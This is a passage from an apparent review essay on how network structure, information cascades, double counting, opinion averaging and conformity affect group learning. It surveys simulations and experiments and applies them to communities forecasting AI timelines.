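In Zollman's models, a researcher switches treatments as soon as the other one looks even slightly better. Frey and Šešelja's *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2018) changed this assumption and several others in his 2010 model. Their two theories start with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. The better theory gradually becomes more successful and the worse one less so, as happened with the bacterial and acid theories of ulcers. Every group therefore gets the right answer eventually, and Frey and Šešelja measured how long it took. They simulated groups of 4 to 11 scientists, with 10,000 runs for each scenario.

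They made the scientists more cautious in two ways. In some runs, a scientist switched theories only after the rival had looked better for ten rounds. In others, she counted the rival as better only if its success rate, by her estimate, was at least 0.1 higher than her own theory's. Without either kind of caution, the cycle still reached a correct consensus faster than the complete network. With either kind, the cycle lost its advantage or became the slower of the two. The reversal that Rosenstock and colleagues never saw in the original model can therefore occur when the scientists are a little more cautious.

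Dense networks still caused problems when scientists were cautious. Frey and Šešelja also examined runs that resembled the ulcer case, in which both theories had supporters from the start. In every scenario they compared, scientists in the complete network spent longer agreeing on the wrong theory than scientists in the cycle. They left out the scenario with the 0.1 margin because it produced no wrong consensus. Scientists in a cycle can abandon a false consensus sooner but still take longer to agree on the correct theory, because it has to spread around the ring. Frey and Šešelja add that making scientists slower to switch theories may help more than changing the network.

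In *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction*, Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018) modeled scientists exchanging arguments. Three rival theories have 85 arguments each, and an argument from one theory can attack an argument from another. A scientist explores her theory piece by piece, and when she discovers an attack on it she looks for a reply. From time to time she counts how many arguments in each theory can be defended, as far as she knows, and leaves her theory if it has fallen too far behind. Scientists work in teams of up to five. Once a week they may also exchange findings with someone outside the team, which takes a day away from research.

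Borg and colleagues varied the chance of this weekly exchange from 30% to 100% in communities of 10 to 100 scientists, again with 10,000 runs. They found no Zollman effect. More exchange made little difference in communities of up to 20, but in those of 30 or more it made the scientists more likely to agree on the best theory, even when one of its rivals was fairly strong.

This challenges Zollman's result less directly than it seems to. Even at the highest setting, scientists hear from about one outsider a week, so the community is far from a complete network, as Borg and colleagues acknowledge. The model also includes both kinds of caution. Scientists are content with any theory that scores at least 90% as well as the best one, and they can stay with an inferior theory for ten evaluations before leaving it. Either kind was enough to remove the cycle's advantage in Frey and Šešelja's model,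 so caution rather than argument may protect these scientists.

### A source that never changes its mind

All the scientists in the models above want the truth, or at least the best payoff. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner added a drug company that wants to sell an inferior drug. The company, a hub in the network, tests only its own drug, reports inflated results to every doctor, and ignores what the doctors find.

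Holman and Bruner had in mind the real case of DES, a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors used to prescribe to prevent miscarriages. By 1954 four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and the largest found that it made miscarriages more common. Manufacturers went on promoting it, and doctors wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s.

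Doctors in the simulation can never settle permanently on the better drug. Once they all use it, the company is the only source of evidence about the other drug, and eventually a doctor is persuaded by its inflated figures to try that drug. She then gets unbiased results from her own patients and shares them, which moves opinion back toward the better drug. In the last 1,000 rounds of a 2,000-round simulation with six doctors, Holman and Bruner found that doctors in a wheel used the better drug 42% of the time, compared with 63% in a complete network. More links helped because unbiased results reached more doctors, so fewer of them had to disprove the company's claims.

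Letting doctors decide whom to trust could help much more. In another version, each doctor gives a source less weight the more statistically surprising its results would be if her beliefs were right. When the company inflated its drug's success rate by 8 percentage points, doctors with fixed links almost never prescribed the better drug, but doctors who could adjust their trust did so 80% of the time. Large exaggerations were easier to detect than small ones. The method sometimes failed because doctors the company had already influenced found its figures unsurprising and kept trusting them.

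In this model, links between readers protect them against a misleading hub, but only if the readers have evidence of their own. If the doctors had no patients and could discuss only the company's figures, they would have no evidence to correct those figures, even in a complete network.

### Work from 2024 to 2026

Recent work has moved further beyond the question of whether a group should have more or fewer links. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, studied hard choices between theories and compared the effects of network density, community size, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive ways of learning, and weak ties. They found that reducing the number of links is only one way to make a group more accurate, and that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources. They want anyone who applies these models to take those resources into account.

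Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2024), in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, model a world where the best option keeps changing. If everyone has adopted the current best option, they will be slow to notice when another becomes better. The model has weak links and strong links, and people learn rapidly from each other through the strong ones. When the world changes fast enough, people connected only by strong links do little better in the long run than if they chose at random. Success rates also change in Frey and Šešelja's model, but the better theory always stays better, so a group that has found it can safely stop looking.

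What people share with each other also matters. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated an eighteenth-century dispute about combustion. On the older theory, a burning substance releases phlogiston and should become lighter. On the newer theory, it takes up oxygen and becomes heavier. In one experiment, eight simulated researchers observed changes in weight, and eight others observed only how much gas was absorbed, where the two theories initially make the same prediction. When the groups told each other only what they expected under each theory, they ended up preferring different theories. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to prefer the oxygen theory.

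Sharing support worked because one group had the decisive evidence and the other did not. The researchers in Hallgren and colleagues' experiment also receive the same observations whatever they believe, so giving up on a theory doesn't stop them from getting evidence about it. The experiment therefore doesn't test Zollman's mechanism, but it shows that two groups can be in regular contact and still fail to share the decisive evidence.

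*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulates networks of language models. Groups made up of either of the two smallest models became confident in known falsehoods in every network tested. Their credences rose almost as fast for false claims as for true ones, so rearranging the links could not help them, and it can do little for people who tend to agree with whatever they hear. Groups of twelve Llama models, by contrast, ended with a credence of only 0.14 in false claims.

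Zollman has accepted that his result is limited. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a 2025 handbook chapter, he cites Rosenstock and colleagues and agrees that the value of diversity depends critically on how hard the problem is. A bandit problem is hard when the options' average payoffs are close together or individual payoffs vary a lot, and a landscape is hard when it has many peaks separated by valleys. People are likely to solve easy problems on their own, so keeping them in disagreement helps little. For hard problems, he still finds that groups do better when their members search in different places, and he counts sparse networks among the ways to achieve this.

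Zollman also discusses Borg and colleagues' models, which he takes to show that the value of communication depends on how people share information and whether they will pass on arguments against their own position. In some of the simulated communities, members did not report the attacks they discovered on their own theories. At the same level of communication, these communities tended to be clearly less successful than ones whose members reported everything, though they finished slightly sooner.

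## Groups that share opinions instead of evidence

In Zollman's model, researchers show one another their results. People on a forum often share only a conclusion, such as "2029", and a reader who sees two people give that date can't tell whether they have separate reasons for it. Models of groups like this contain no experiments, so nobody can give up on an option too early. Errors in these models arise because people can't tell, or don't ask, how much evidence supports what others say.

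### Information cascades

In an information cascade, one person after another follows earlier public opinions and so stops revealing their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch named the phenomenon in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model of herd behaviour the same year.

A game with marbles shows how a cascade starts. A bag contains either twice as many red marbles as blue or twice as many blue as red, and both are equally likely. Players take turns drawing one marble, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing which colour they think is more common. They hear all the earlier announcements and want only to be right. A player who thinks either colour is equally likely to be the more common one flips a coin to decide which to announce. Suppose the bag is mostly blue.

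1. Ann happens to draw a red marble. For her, the odds that the bag is mostly red are 2:1, so she says "red".
2. Bob draws a blue marble, which cancels out Ann's red one. He flips a coin and says "red".
3. Carol also draws blue. She knows that Ann drew red, but Bob may have drawn red or flipped a coin. He would say "red" with probability 5/6 if the bag were mostly red and 2/3 if it were mostly blue, so his announcement has a likelihood ratio of 5/4. The two announcements together give odds of 2.5:1 for red. Carol's own marble halves them to 1.25:1, and she says "red".
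4. Dan realises that Carol would have said "red" whatever she drew. Her announcement tells him nothing, so he is in the same position as she was. He says "red", and so does everyone after him.

Most of the marbles that people go on to draw will be blue, but nobody will ever say so.

If each person's private evidence is right with probability *p*, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula for the chance that the group settles on the right answer is

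*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

In the marble game *p* is 2/3, so the group is right 5/7 of the time, or 71%. A player who ignored everyone else would be right 67% of the time. Hearing a thousand opinions is therefore only slightly better than looking at one marble. If 101 players had shown each other their marbles and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about 0.03% of the time.

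Everyone in this game is rational, and nobody is overconfident. Based on the announcements alone, Dan's credence that the bag is mostly red is 5/7. It stays at 5/7 however many more people say "red", because anyone who understands cascades knows that announcements after the first two add no evidence.

Cascades are therefore fragile. If somebody holds up a blue marble for all to see, the odds fall from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1, and the next player to draw blue will say "blue". Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the outcome for 1,000 people who decide in turn, with private evidence that is right 75% of the time. The group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time if no evidence becomes public, 86% if one piece does on average, and 98% if ten do. So more evidence corrects a cascade if everyone can see it, but more private evidence of the same strength has no effect, because the people who have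 it don't act on it.

A well-informed person can make a group's judgment worse by speaking first. If the first speaker is known to be slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else copies them immediately, and the group uses only one person's evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), mentions an old precaution from the Talmud, which says that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority.

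### What prevents a cascade

A cascade can last only if nobody has private evidence strong enough to overturn it. Suppose a few players may draw a large handful of marbles instead of one. If one of them says "blue" after a thousand people have said "red", the others can infer that she has unusually strong evidence, and her announcement may outweigh all the earlier ones. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that a group eventually settles on the right answer if there is no limit to how strong private evidence can be, even if very strong evidence is rare. But Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their review that learning may be too slow for an observer to distinguish from no learning at all.

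Precise opinions also help. If the players announced their credences, Ann would say 0.67 and Bob 0.5, and Carol could work out exactly what both had drawn. A forum whose members post exact probabilities may therefore be safer than one whose members say only that their timelines are "short" or "long". But the scale has to be fine enough for weak evidence to change the answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that when private evidence is right only 51% of the time, a scale with 49 possible answers works no better than one with three. Likewise, a forecaster whose evidence justifies a shift of one month will probably not change a date given in whole years.

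Incentives can lead people to copy each other even when they can give precise answers. In Banerjee's model, people can name any number on a continuous scale but gain only by naming exactly the right one. Someone who thinks an earlier speaker may have known the answer does better to copy that speaker's number than to adjust it slightly, so cascades still form.

In the most worrying variation for forecasters, people must pay for private evidence. Suppose players must pay a penny to look at a marble, and Ann pays. Whatever colour Bob might draw, repeating Ann's answer would be at least as good as any other guess, so he saves his penny. Everyone after him does the same, so the whole group relies on a single marble. The review finds that a small cost can stop a group from learning the truth even when very strong private evidence is available, because people eventually stop looking for it. Working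 out an AI timeline from scratch takes much more effort than looking at a marble.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Players in a cascade model reason perfectly about what earlier speakers knew. On a forum, that would require knowing who had read whom. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2017) instead study people who each state an exact credence and assume that everyone else's stated credence rests only on that person's private evidence.

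Suppose the marble players reason this way. Ann and Bob draw red, and the next eight players draw blue. Ann announces odds of 2:1 for red. Bob combines these with his own marble and announces 4:1. Carol treats the two announcements as independent, which gives 8:1, and halves this for her blue marble to get 4:1. But Bob's 4:1 already included Ann's marble, so Carol has counted it twice. Dan multiplies all three announcements and halves the result, which gives 16:1. The tenth player announces odds of 2^256 to 1 for red, which is near certainty. With two red marbles and eight blue ones, the correct odds are 64:1 for blue.

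Suppose instead that each player hears only the player before them. Ann and Bob again say 2:1 and 4:1. Carol halves Bob's figure to 2:1, Dan halves hers to 1:1, and the tenth player arrives at 64:1 for blue, which is exactly right. Each announcement includes all the earlier evidence once, so a player who hears only one announcement can't count any of it twice.

Dasaratha and He prove that in their model such people are more likely to end up wrong when they have more links. Their experiment with networks of 40 people was consistent with this. This is the nearest equivalent to the Zollman effect among people who share opinions, but it depends on people making a mistake in reasoning. More private evidence does little to fix the problem, because the players count a new marble once but count Ann's and Bob's again each time somebody speaks. The players would do better to ask one another what they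 had drawn.

### Averaging and hubs

In the marble game everyone speaks once. Forum members can revise their opinions many times, and the standard model of this is the averaging model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person repeatedly moves to a weighted average of the opinions he or she sees. If *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s estimate in round *t*, say of the year in which some AI milestone will arrive, then

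*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁(*t*) + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(*t*)

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, and each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone can affect everyone else, at least through intermediaries, the estimates normally converge to a single number:

consensus = *s*₁*x*₁(0) + *s*₂*x*₂(0) + … + *s*ₙ*x*ₙ(0)

The numbers *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, which also add up to 1, measure how much each person's first opinion influences the outcome. A person's influence is the sum of the weights that people give her, each multiplied by the influence of the person giving it, so she has more influence if influential people give her more weight.

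Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when this consensus approaches the truth as the group grows. They assumed that each person starts with the true value plus an independent error that is zero on average. Their answer is that the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. To see why, suppose each first error has a standard deviation of σ. The error of the consensus then has a standard deviation of

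σ√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

With equal influence this is σ/√*n*, which shrinks as the group grows. But if one person always keeps a share *s* of the influence, it never falls below *s*σ.

Take one hub and 100 readers, each of whom starts with an independent error of 10 years (standard deviation). Every reader puts half their weight on the hub and half on themselves. The hub puts half its weight on itself and spreads the other half evenly over the readers. If the hub's influence is *h*, the readers' combined influence is 1 − *h*, so

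*h* = ½*h* + ½(1 − *h*) = ½

The hub has half the influence on the consensus, and each of the 100 readers has 0.5%. The standard deviation of the consensus error is 10 × √(0.5² + 100 × 0.005²), or about 5.0 years. An equal average of all 101 first opinions would have an error of about 1.0 year. With 10,000 readers, the error of the equal average would fall to about 0.1 years, but the consensus error would still be about 5 years.

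The readers again make the mistake of counting something twice. Suppose the milestone will arrive in 2035. The hub first says 2045, and the readers' first guesses average 2035. In the first round, each reader hears one opinion as good as their own and sensibly averages the two. The hub takes in all the readers' opinions and moves to 2040. A careful reader could now work out that the hub had moved halfway from 2045 towards the readers' average, so that average must be 2035. The reader could also see that an average of 100 opinions deserves far more trust than the hub's first guess. Instead, the readers treat 2040 as a fresh opinion and average again. Everyone ends up at 2040, even though the group had enough evidence to get very close to the right answer.

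The effect of changing the weights is easy to misjudge. The table shows the hub's influence among the same 101 people, calculated with Golub and Jackson's formula.

| Weight each reader gives the hub | Weight the hub gives the readers in total | Hub's influence | Error of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 5.0 years |
| 50% | 99% (the hub weights all 101 opinions equally) | 34% | 3.4 years |
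| 50% | 0% | 100% | 10.0 years |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1.0 year |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 5.0 years |

A hub that ignores its readers eventually brings everyone round to its own first opinion, so the group does no better than one person guessing alone. A widely read report that is never revised could have this effect. A hub's influence depends on how much attention it receives compared with how much it gives. In the last row, the readers hardly listen to the hub, but it still ends up with half the influence because it hardly listens to them either. The group just takes longer to agree.

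An influential hub isn't always bad. If the hub's error were 1 year instead of 10, it would be as accurate as the average of all 100 readers and would deserve exactly half the influence. Zollman notes in his handbook chapter that averaging groups do best when the more reliable members have more connections. When everyone is equally reliable, he says, the groups closest to the truth are those in which everyone has the same number of links, whether to two others or to everyone else. In his simulations of small groups of scientists, the number of links mattered and inequality in links did not, which is the reverse of what happens when people average opinions. Whether a community is "too connected" therefore depends on whether its members share opinions or evidence.

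Both the formula and the example assume that people start with independent errors. If all 100 readers had based their first opinions on the same misleading benchmark, no set of weights would remove the error. The model also assumes that everybody starts with an opinion, whereas Clarke suspected that few people who quote a timeline had worked one out. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers groups in which many people start without an opinion. An opinion's weight in the final consensus then depends largely on how many people are closer to its source than to any other source in the network, and how well connected those people are. Even a network that would normally combine everyone's evidence well may use only a fraction of it.

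### Conformity

People may also know better and go along with the group anyway. In the early 1720s, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu tried to persuade English doctors to adopt variolation, which protected people from smallpox by giving them a mild case of it. Her own physician, Charles Maitland, knew that it worked but was reluctant to perform it in front of his colleagues. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, use this case to introduce a bandit model in which scientists like to do what their neighbours do. A scientist values a treatment at

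expected success rate + *k*(*a* − *b*)

where *a* is the number of neighbours who used it in the last round, *b* is the number who used the alternative, and *k* is the strength of the wish to conform.

Suppose one treatment works 50% of the time and the other 55%, and *k* is 0.1. If a scientist has one more neighbour using the worse treatment than the better one, conformity adds 0.1 to the value of the worse treatment and subtracts 0.1 from the value of the better one. The combined shift of 0.2 is four times the real difference between the treatments. Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten in random networks. When *k* was 0.0005, everyone ended up using the better treatment in 96% of runs. When *k* was 0.1, this happened in 55% of runs, little better than chance. With five treatments and a *k* of 0.5, groups found the best one 19% of the time, about as often as by picking at random.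 Without conformity, they found it more than 88% of the time.

These scientists see all their neighbours' data, and some go on using the worse treatment while correctly believing that the other is better. When *k* was 1, everyone acted alike in 99% of runs but also believed the same thing in only about 16%, so unanimous behaviour was very weak evidence of what people thought. More evidence can't help someone who already has the right belief and won't act on it. Weatherall and O'Connor found that conformity did less damage when the better treatment had a larger advantage, and that groups usually learned more when scientists occasionally ignored their neighbours and did what they thought best. Whether conformity is irrational depends on what people want. It is sensible for a doctor who fears ridicule more than a slightly worse success rate.

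Connections matter here because they carry social pressure as well as data. With *k* at 0.1, scientists in a cycle settled on the better treatment 87% of the time, compared with 57% in a wheel. In a cycle, a scientist on the border between two camps has one neighbour in each, so the pressures cancel out and she can follow the evidence. In a wheel, the hub has the most influence but is also under the most pressure. A hub that can ignore that pressure may do some good, as Princess Caroline did when she had two of her daughters variolated in 1722 and the English nobility followed her example.

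Forecasters who publish only their conclusions may be closer to the people in a model by Aydin Mohseni and Cole Williams, which Weatherall and O'Connor describe. These people share opinions instead of data and adjust what they say towards what their neighbours have said, while listeners allow for this. The group always reaches the truth in the long run, but in the short run it does well in a cycle and badly in a star, where stated opinions carry little information. Scientists in Weatherall and O'Connor's own model can permanently fail to reach the truth, so the long-run result may depend on how cleverly listeners interpret what they hear.

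Following the majority can also make people more accurate. In another of Zollman's models, from 2010, people start with independent private evidence that is usually right, state an opinion, and then repeatedly adopt the majority view among their neighbours. This often helps because a majority of independent opinions is more reliable than one. Weatherall and O'Connor accept this but think copying adds little when people have a better way to pool what they know, such as sharing the evidence itself.

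These mechanisms look much the same from outside, because each produces a community in which nearly everyone agrees. However, they need different remedies. For example, publishing private data would break a cascade, but it would not help the scientists in Zollman's model, who already publish all of theirs.

| Mechanism | What people share | Must anyone reason badly? | What breaks the error |
|---|---|---|---|
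| Zollman effect | Results of their own trials | No | Someone keeps testing the option that the others have abandoned |
| Information cascade | A choice or a coarse opinion | No | Public evidence, or private evidence strong enough to overturn the run |
| Double counting | Estimates or credences | Yes, by ignoring overlap | People trace opinions back to the original evidence and count it once |
| Conformity | Results and visible choices | No, if they value fitting in | A larger reward for being right, or people who sometimes act on their own beliefs |

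## Experiments with connected groups of people

Simulated people follow the rules the modeller sets. Zollman's scientists respond to every result exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and the readers in the averaging model ignore where an opinion came from. To find out what real people do, experimenters have put volunteers into small networks, usually on computers, and controlled who could see whose answers. Many of these experiments set either a search task, in which people try out solutions and learn at once how well each one scores, or an estimation task, in which they guess a number, look at other people's guesses and revise their own.

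### Searching for a solution

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers that earned points according to a hidden rule, and showed them how their network neighbours were doing. In one experiment, group members tended to settle on similar solutions even when a different one was equally good. In two more experiments, networks built from cliques of near neighbours did better when the problem called for broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better when less exploration was needed. This agrees with the simulations, in which having few links helps only with hard problems.

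A larger study had the opposite result. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding spot. Mason and Watts chose a map with features thought to favour slow networks, but groups still did better in efficient networks, where few steps separate any two members. Zollman's handbook chapter lists this study among those in which limiting information can help a group, but the study's main finding is that faster communication helped.

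However, Mason and Watts varied only the arrangement of the links, not their number. Each player saw three others, so every network had 24 of the 120 possible links, a density of 0.2. The experiment shows that a group can do well when good solutions spread quickly, but not how the players would have done if each had seen all 15 others.

The players' behaviour may explain the result. They explored more in efficient networks, and were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three neighbours already had it. In a network of cliques, a player's neighbours can also see each other and so tend to have the same solution, which makes it look popular. Forecasters could make the same mistake if they took agreement among people who read one another as a reason to stop looking. *Individual vs. Group Success in Social Networks* (Mason, 2011) describes a game of this kind in which individual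 players gained by copying others' solutions, but the group gained when players explored.

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) found a large benefit from fewer connections. Players mixed ingredients to make a remedy for a virus. Certain mixtures unlocked new ingredients along one of two paths, and each new ingredient made better remedies possible. After three discoveries on each path, a group could combine them into a better remedy than either path offered alone. Players worked in groups of six and had 72 trials each. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies. The other groups were split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's remedies until the second half of the game, when players occasionally visited another pair.

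None of the 12 fully connected groups completed both paths, while seven of the 12 partly connected groups did. If connections made no difference, a split this extreme would occur by chance only about once in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups led at first, because players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. But these groups stopped improving after 35 trials on average. Once players had gone some way down one path, they didn't want to start on the other, because that meant accepting worse remedies for a while.

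Separation didn't always help. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, pairs started on different paths but all switched to one after seeing a better remedy during a visit. These two groups lost the transient diversity they needed because their pairs switched too soon.

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict between their results and Mason and Watts's to the difference between the tasks. A player on the map could jump anywhere, so one lucky guess could get a group out of a poor spot. In the remedy game, no single guess could make up for the steps a group had skipped. The remedy game is the better comparison for AI forecasting if a good forecast requires somebody to spend months developing an unfashionable method before it gives sensible answers, but the map is better if anyone can test a new idea in an afternoon.

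The participants in another experiment had skills closer to a forecaster's. For *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 people trained in statistics to build models that predicted, for instance, a company's weekly sales. Each model could include or leave out any of 14 variables, so there were 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, players could change one variable or copy somebody else's model. In each of eight trials, two groups, usually of ten people, worked on the same problem. Players in one group saw the four best models found by anyone, while players in the other saw the models of their four nearest neighbours on a ring.

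After one round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the ring groups. By the end, the ring groups had won all eight trials, which would happen by chance about once in 256. Their best model was 20% better on average, and in four trials they found the best model possible, which no fully connected group ever did. People explored equally often in both networks, but those in the ring started from more varied models, so the same amount of exploration covered a wider range of models. A ring of ten in which everyone has four neighbours has 20 of the 45 possible links, so a group doesn't have to be very sparse to benefit.

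The list of the four best models was rather like the front page of a forum, where everyone sees the same few items, except that it ranked models by how well they predicted instead of by votes. The software returned players to their old model whenever a change made it worse. Brackbill and Centola wanted to study people under pressure to improve at every step, such as those in a business that discourages risk. A researcher who can spend a year on an idea that looks bad at first has more freedom than their players did.

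### Whom people copy

The results may also conflict because people copied in different ways. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 people searching a landscape with many peaks. Each person looked at a few contacts and considered copying either the highest-scoring solution or the most common one. In the long run, slow networks did better when people followed the highest scorer, while efficient networks did better when they followed the most common solution. The same reversal appeared on the landscape from Mason and Watts's experiment, where the real players seem to have given some weight to popularity.

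In every network, following the most common solution worked better than following the highest scorer. The simulated people adopted a solution only if it scored higher than their own, and otherwise went back to exploring. The most common solution among three contacts often didn't score higher, so people explored more. Forecasters can't make this comparison, because nobody knows yet which of two dates will prove closer. A forecaster who adopts the most common date therefore skips the check that made conformity useful in the simulation.

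Real people mix these strategies. *Learning along with others* (Goldstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that players imitated popular options, high-scoring options and options similar to their own. Players who imitated tended to do well, and so did players whose groups contained many imitators. Copying can therefore help a group, which would waste most of its discoveries if nobody copied.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates groups whose members can either copy each other or work together to find solutions that neither would have found alone. Highly connected groups do best when their members mostly collaborate, while slow networks do best when their members mostly copy. Groups that only copy often do worse than people working alone. These simulated results are relevant to forums, where two people may critique each other's forecasts or merely repeat them, but they still need testing on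 real people.

None of these search experiments closely reproduces Zollman's model. Each remedy or statistical model scored the same every time, so nobody gave up on a good one because of an unlucky trial. The groups failed because they converged on the best solution found so far, as in Grim's simulations. Many experimenters have studied bandit problems, but with people who choose alone, and Zollman warns against applying those findings uncritically to groups.

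### Estimating a number

A group's average guess is often more accurate than most of its members' guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The exact relationship is

(average guess − truth)² = average of (each guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

Suppose a milestone will arrive in 2034 and three forecasters say 2028, 2030 and 2038. Their average is 2032, which is two years off, so its squared error is 4. This equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts (22.7) minus their variance (18.7). If the forecasters talk and all settle on 2032, the average squared error falls to 4 and the variance to 0. The typical forecaster has improved and the group's average is no worse. But the original forecasts spanned 2028 to 2038, a range that included the right answer, and an outsider who now sees three people agree on 2032 may think the matter is settled.

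In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts about Switzerland such as its population density. The students estimated each fact five times. Between estimates, they saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's individual answers. When they could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become significantly more accurate. The students still became more confident, which is the most worrying result for anyone who reads forecasts, because their confidence came from agreement and not from new evidence.

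A group's average estimate can change as its members' estimates become more alike. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, had 1,360 people estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, in groups of 40. In some groups, everyone had the same number of neighbours, so there was no central member. In others, one central member was connected to everyone else. People guessed alone, then revised twice after seeing the average of their neighbours' guesses. In groups without a central member, the average guess became more accurate even as people's guesses became more alike.

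The averaging model doesn't predict this improvement if everyone is equally willing to move. In a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, upward and downward revisions would then cancel out, and the group's average would stay the same. The average improved because people with accurate guesses tended to revise them less. Suppose a jar holds 500 sweets and two people guess 500 and 300. If the accurate guesser moves a tenth of the way towards the other, to 480, and the inaccurate one moves halfway, to 400, their average rises from 400 to 440.

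Groups with a central member moved towards that person's first guess, as the averaging model predicts. This made the group's average more accurate when the guess pulled it towards the truth and less accurate when it pulled the other way. The central member had no special expertise, so their influence came entirely from their position in the network. The experiment shows that people don't give an opinion less weight when everyone else has seen it too. It doesn't show that following a widely read AI forecast is a mistake, since the forecast may be widely read because it is good.

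Whether links run both ways may also matter. According to *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems*, centralised networks can help people search for solutions if information flows in both directions along each link. These benefits don't appear in one-way networks with a core and a periphery, which are typical of online communities.

*The Kind of Group You Want to Belong To* (Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson, 2015) compares a complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, with a small-world network, in which most links are local but a few connect distant members. In one of its experiments, the small-world network had smaller errors, both for individuals and for the group as a whole. Zollman points out that this contradicts the averaging model, which ranks the complete network among the best. So fewer links can help people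 who share only estimates, though one comparison between two networks is weak evidence for a general rule.

Experiments have also given conflicting results on whether people count the same evidence twice. Zollman cites work by Corazzini and colleagues (2012) in which people did not sufficiently discount repeated information. But in *Treasure Hunt*, a field experiment on how information spreads through conversation, the data were most consistent with people keeping track of where information came from and so avoiding double counting. Information in that experiment travelled at most two steps from its source, and people passed it on imperfectly. Keeping track of sources is presumably harder on a forum, where an argument may pass through a dozen posts.

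### Cascades in the laboratory

Other experimenters have had people play versions of the marble game. Zollman's survey finds that groups mostly behave as the theory of information cascades predicts and fail to use all the evidence their members hold. Individuals are less predictable, and some trust their own marble when, according to the theory, they should follow the crowd. This helps later players, because an announcement then reveals something about the marble that player drew.

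Players also strengthen cascades by failing to realise that announcements late in a run carry almost no information. They become more convinced as the run gets longer, so a player who receives stronger evidence, which should be enough to break the cascade, doesn't always act on it. A community in this state could fail to respond to a good argument for a different date.

Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) charged players for private evidence, and the players bought it more often than was in their own interest. The group can gain from this, much as it gains from people who explore. Hung and Plott (2001) found that people behaved differently when their reward depended on the majority being right or on agreeing with others.

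### Questions that take years to answer

Whether extra links between people help depends on what people can learn from them. In a search task, links show people where the good solutions are, but may lead everyone to search in the same place. In an estimation task, people can't see whose guess is best, so the result depends on who influences whom and on whether the better-informed people stick to their estimates. Forecasting AI timelines combines features of both tasks.

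| | Search experiments | Estimation experiments | AI timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people share | Solutions and their scores | Guesses | Dates, arguments and data |
| When they learn how good an answer is | Within seconds or minutes | After the last guess, if at all | Often years later |
| What they start with | Different solutions | Mostly separate impressions | Partly the same reports |

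Stating a date is most like estimation, since nobody can score the forecast when it is made. But the improvement Becker and colleagues found may not carry over, because it requires accurate people to be more stubborn. That is plausible for calories, since someone who cooks has some idea of how much they know. Nobody has watched transformative AI arrive before, so a forecaster who won't change their date may be well informed or just stubborn.

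Developing a forecasting method is more like search. Forecasters can try different ways of extrapolating from benchmarks or modelling the automation of research, and they can copy a method that seems to work. Short-term predictions give them some of the feedback that players in a search experiment get. But a method may predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about a milestone ten years away. In that case, a group that copies the highest scorer will converge on the wrong method.

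Geopolitical forecasting tournaments more closely resemble forecasting AI timelines. In one that began in 2011, the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in teams whose members could exchange information and reasons. The teams were more accurate, which is evidence against the idea that forecasters should avoid talking to one another. However, most of the questions were settled within about a year, so the volunteers regularly learned how accurate they were. The researchers also didn't compare densely connected teams with sparsely connected ones.

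None of these experiments assigned forecasters to different networks and asked them to forecast a single, unprecedented event many years away. They also did not test what happens when most of a group starts from one influential report and can check only part of its evidence.

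## Whom AI timeline forecasters read and defer to

The available information about timeline forecasters' sources comes from one small survey, forecasters' writing about their own evidence, and descriptions of the community by insiders and outsiders. No study has measured who reads whom.

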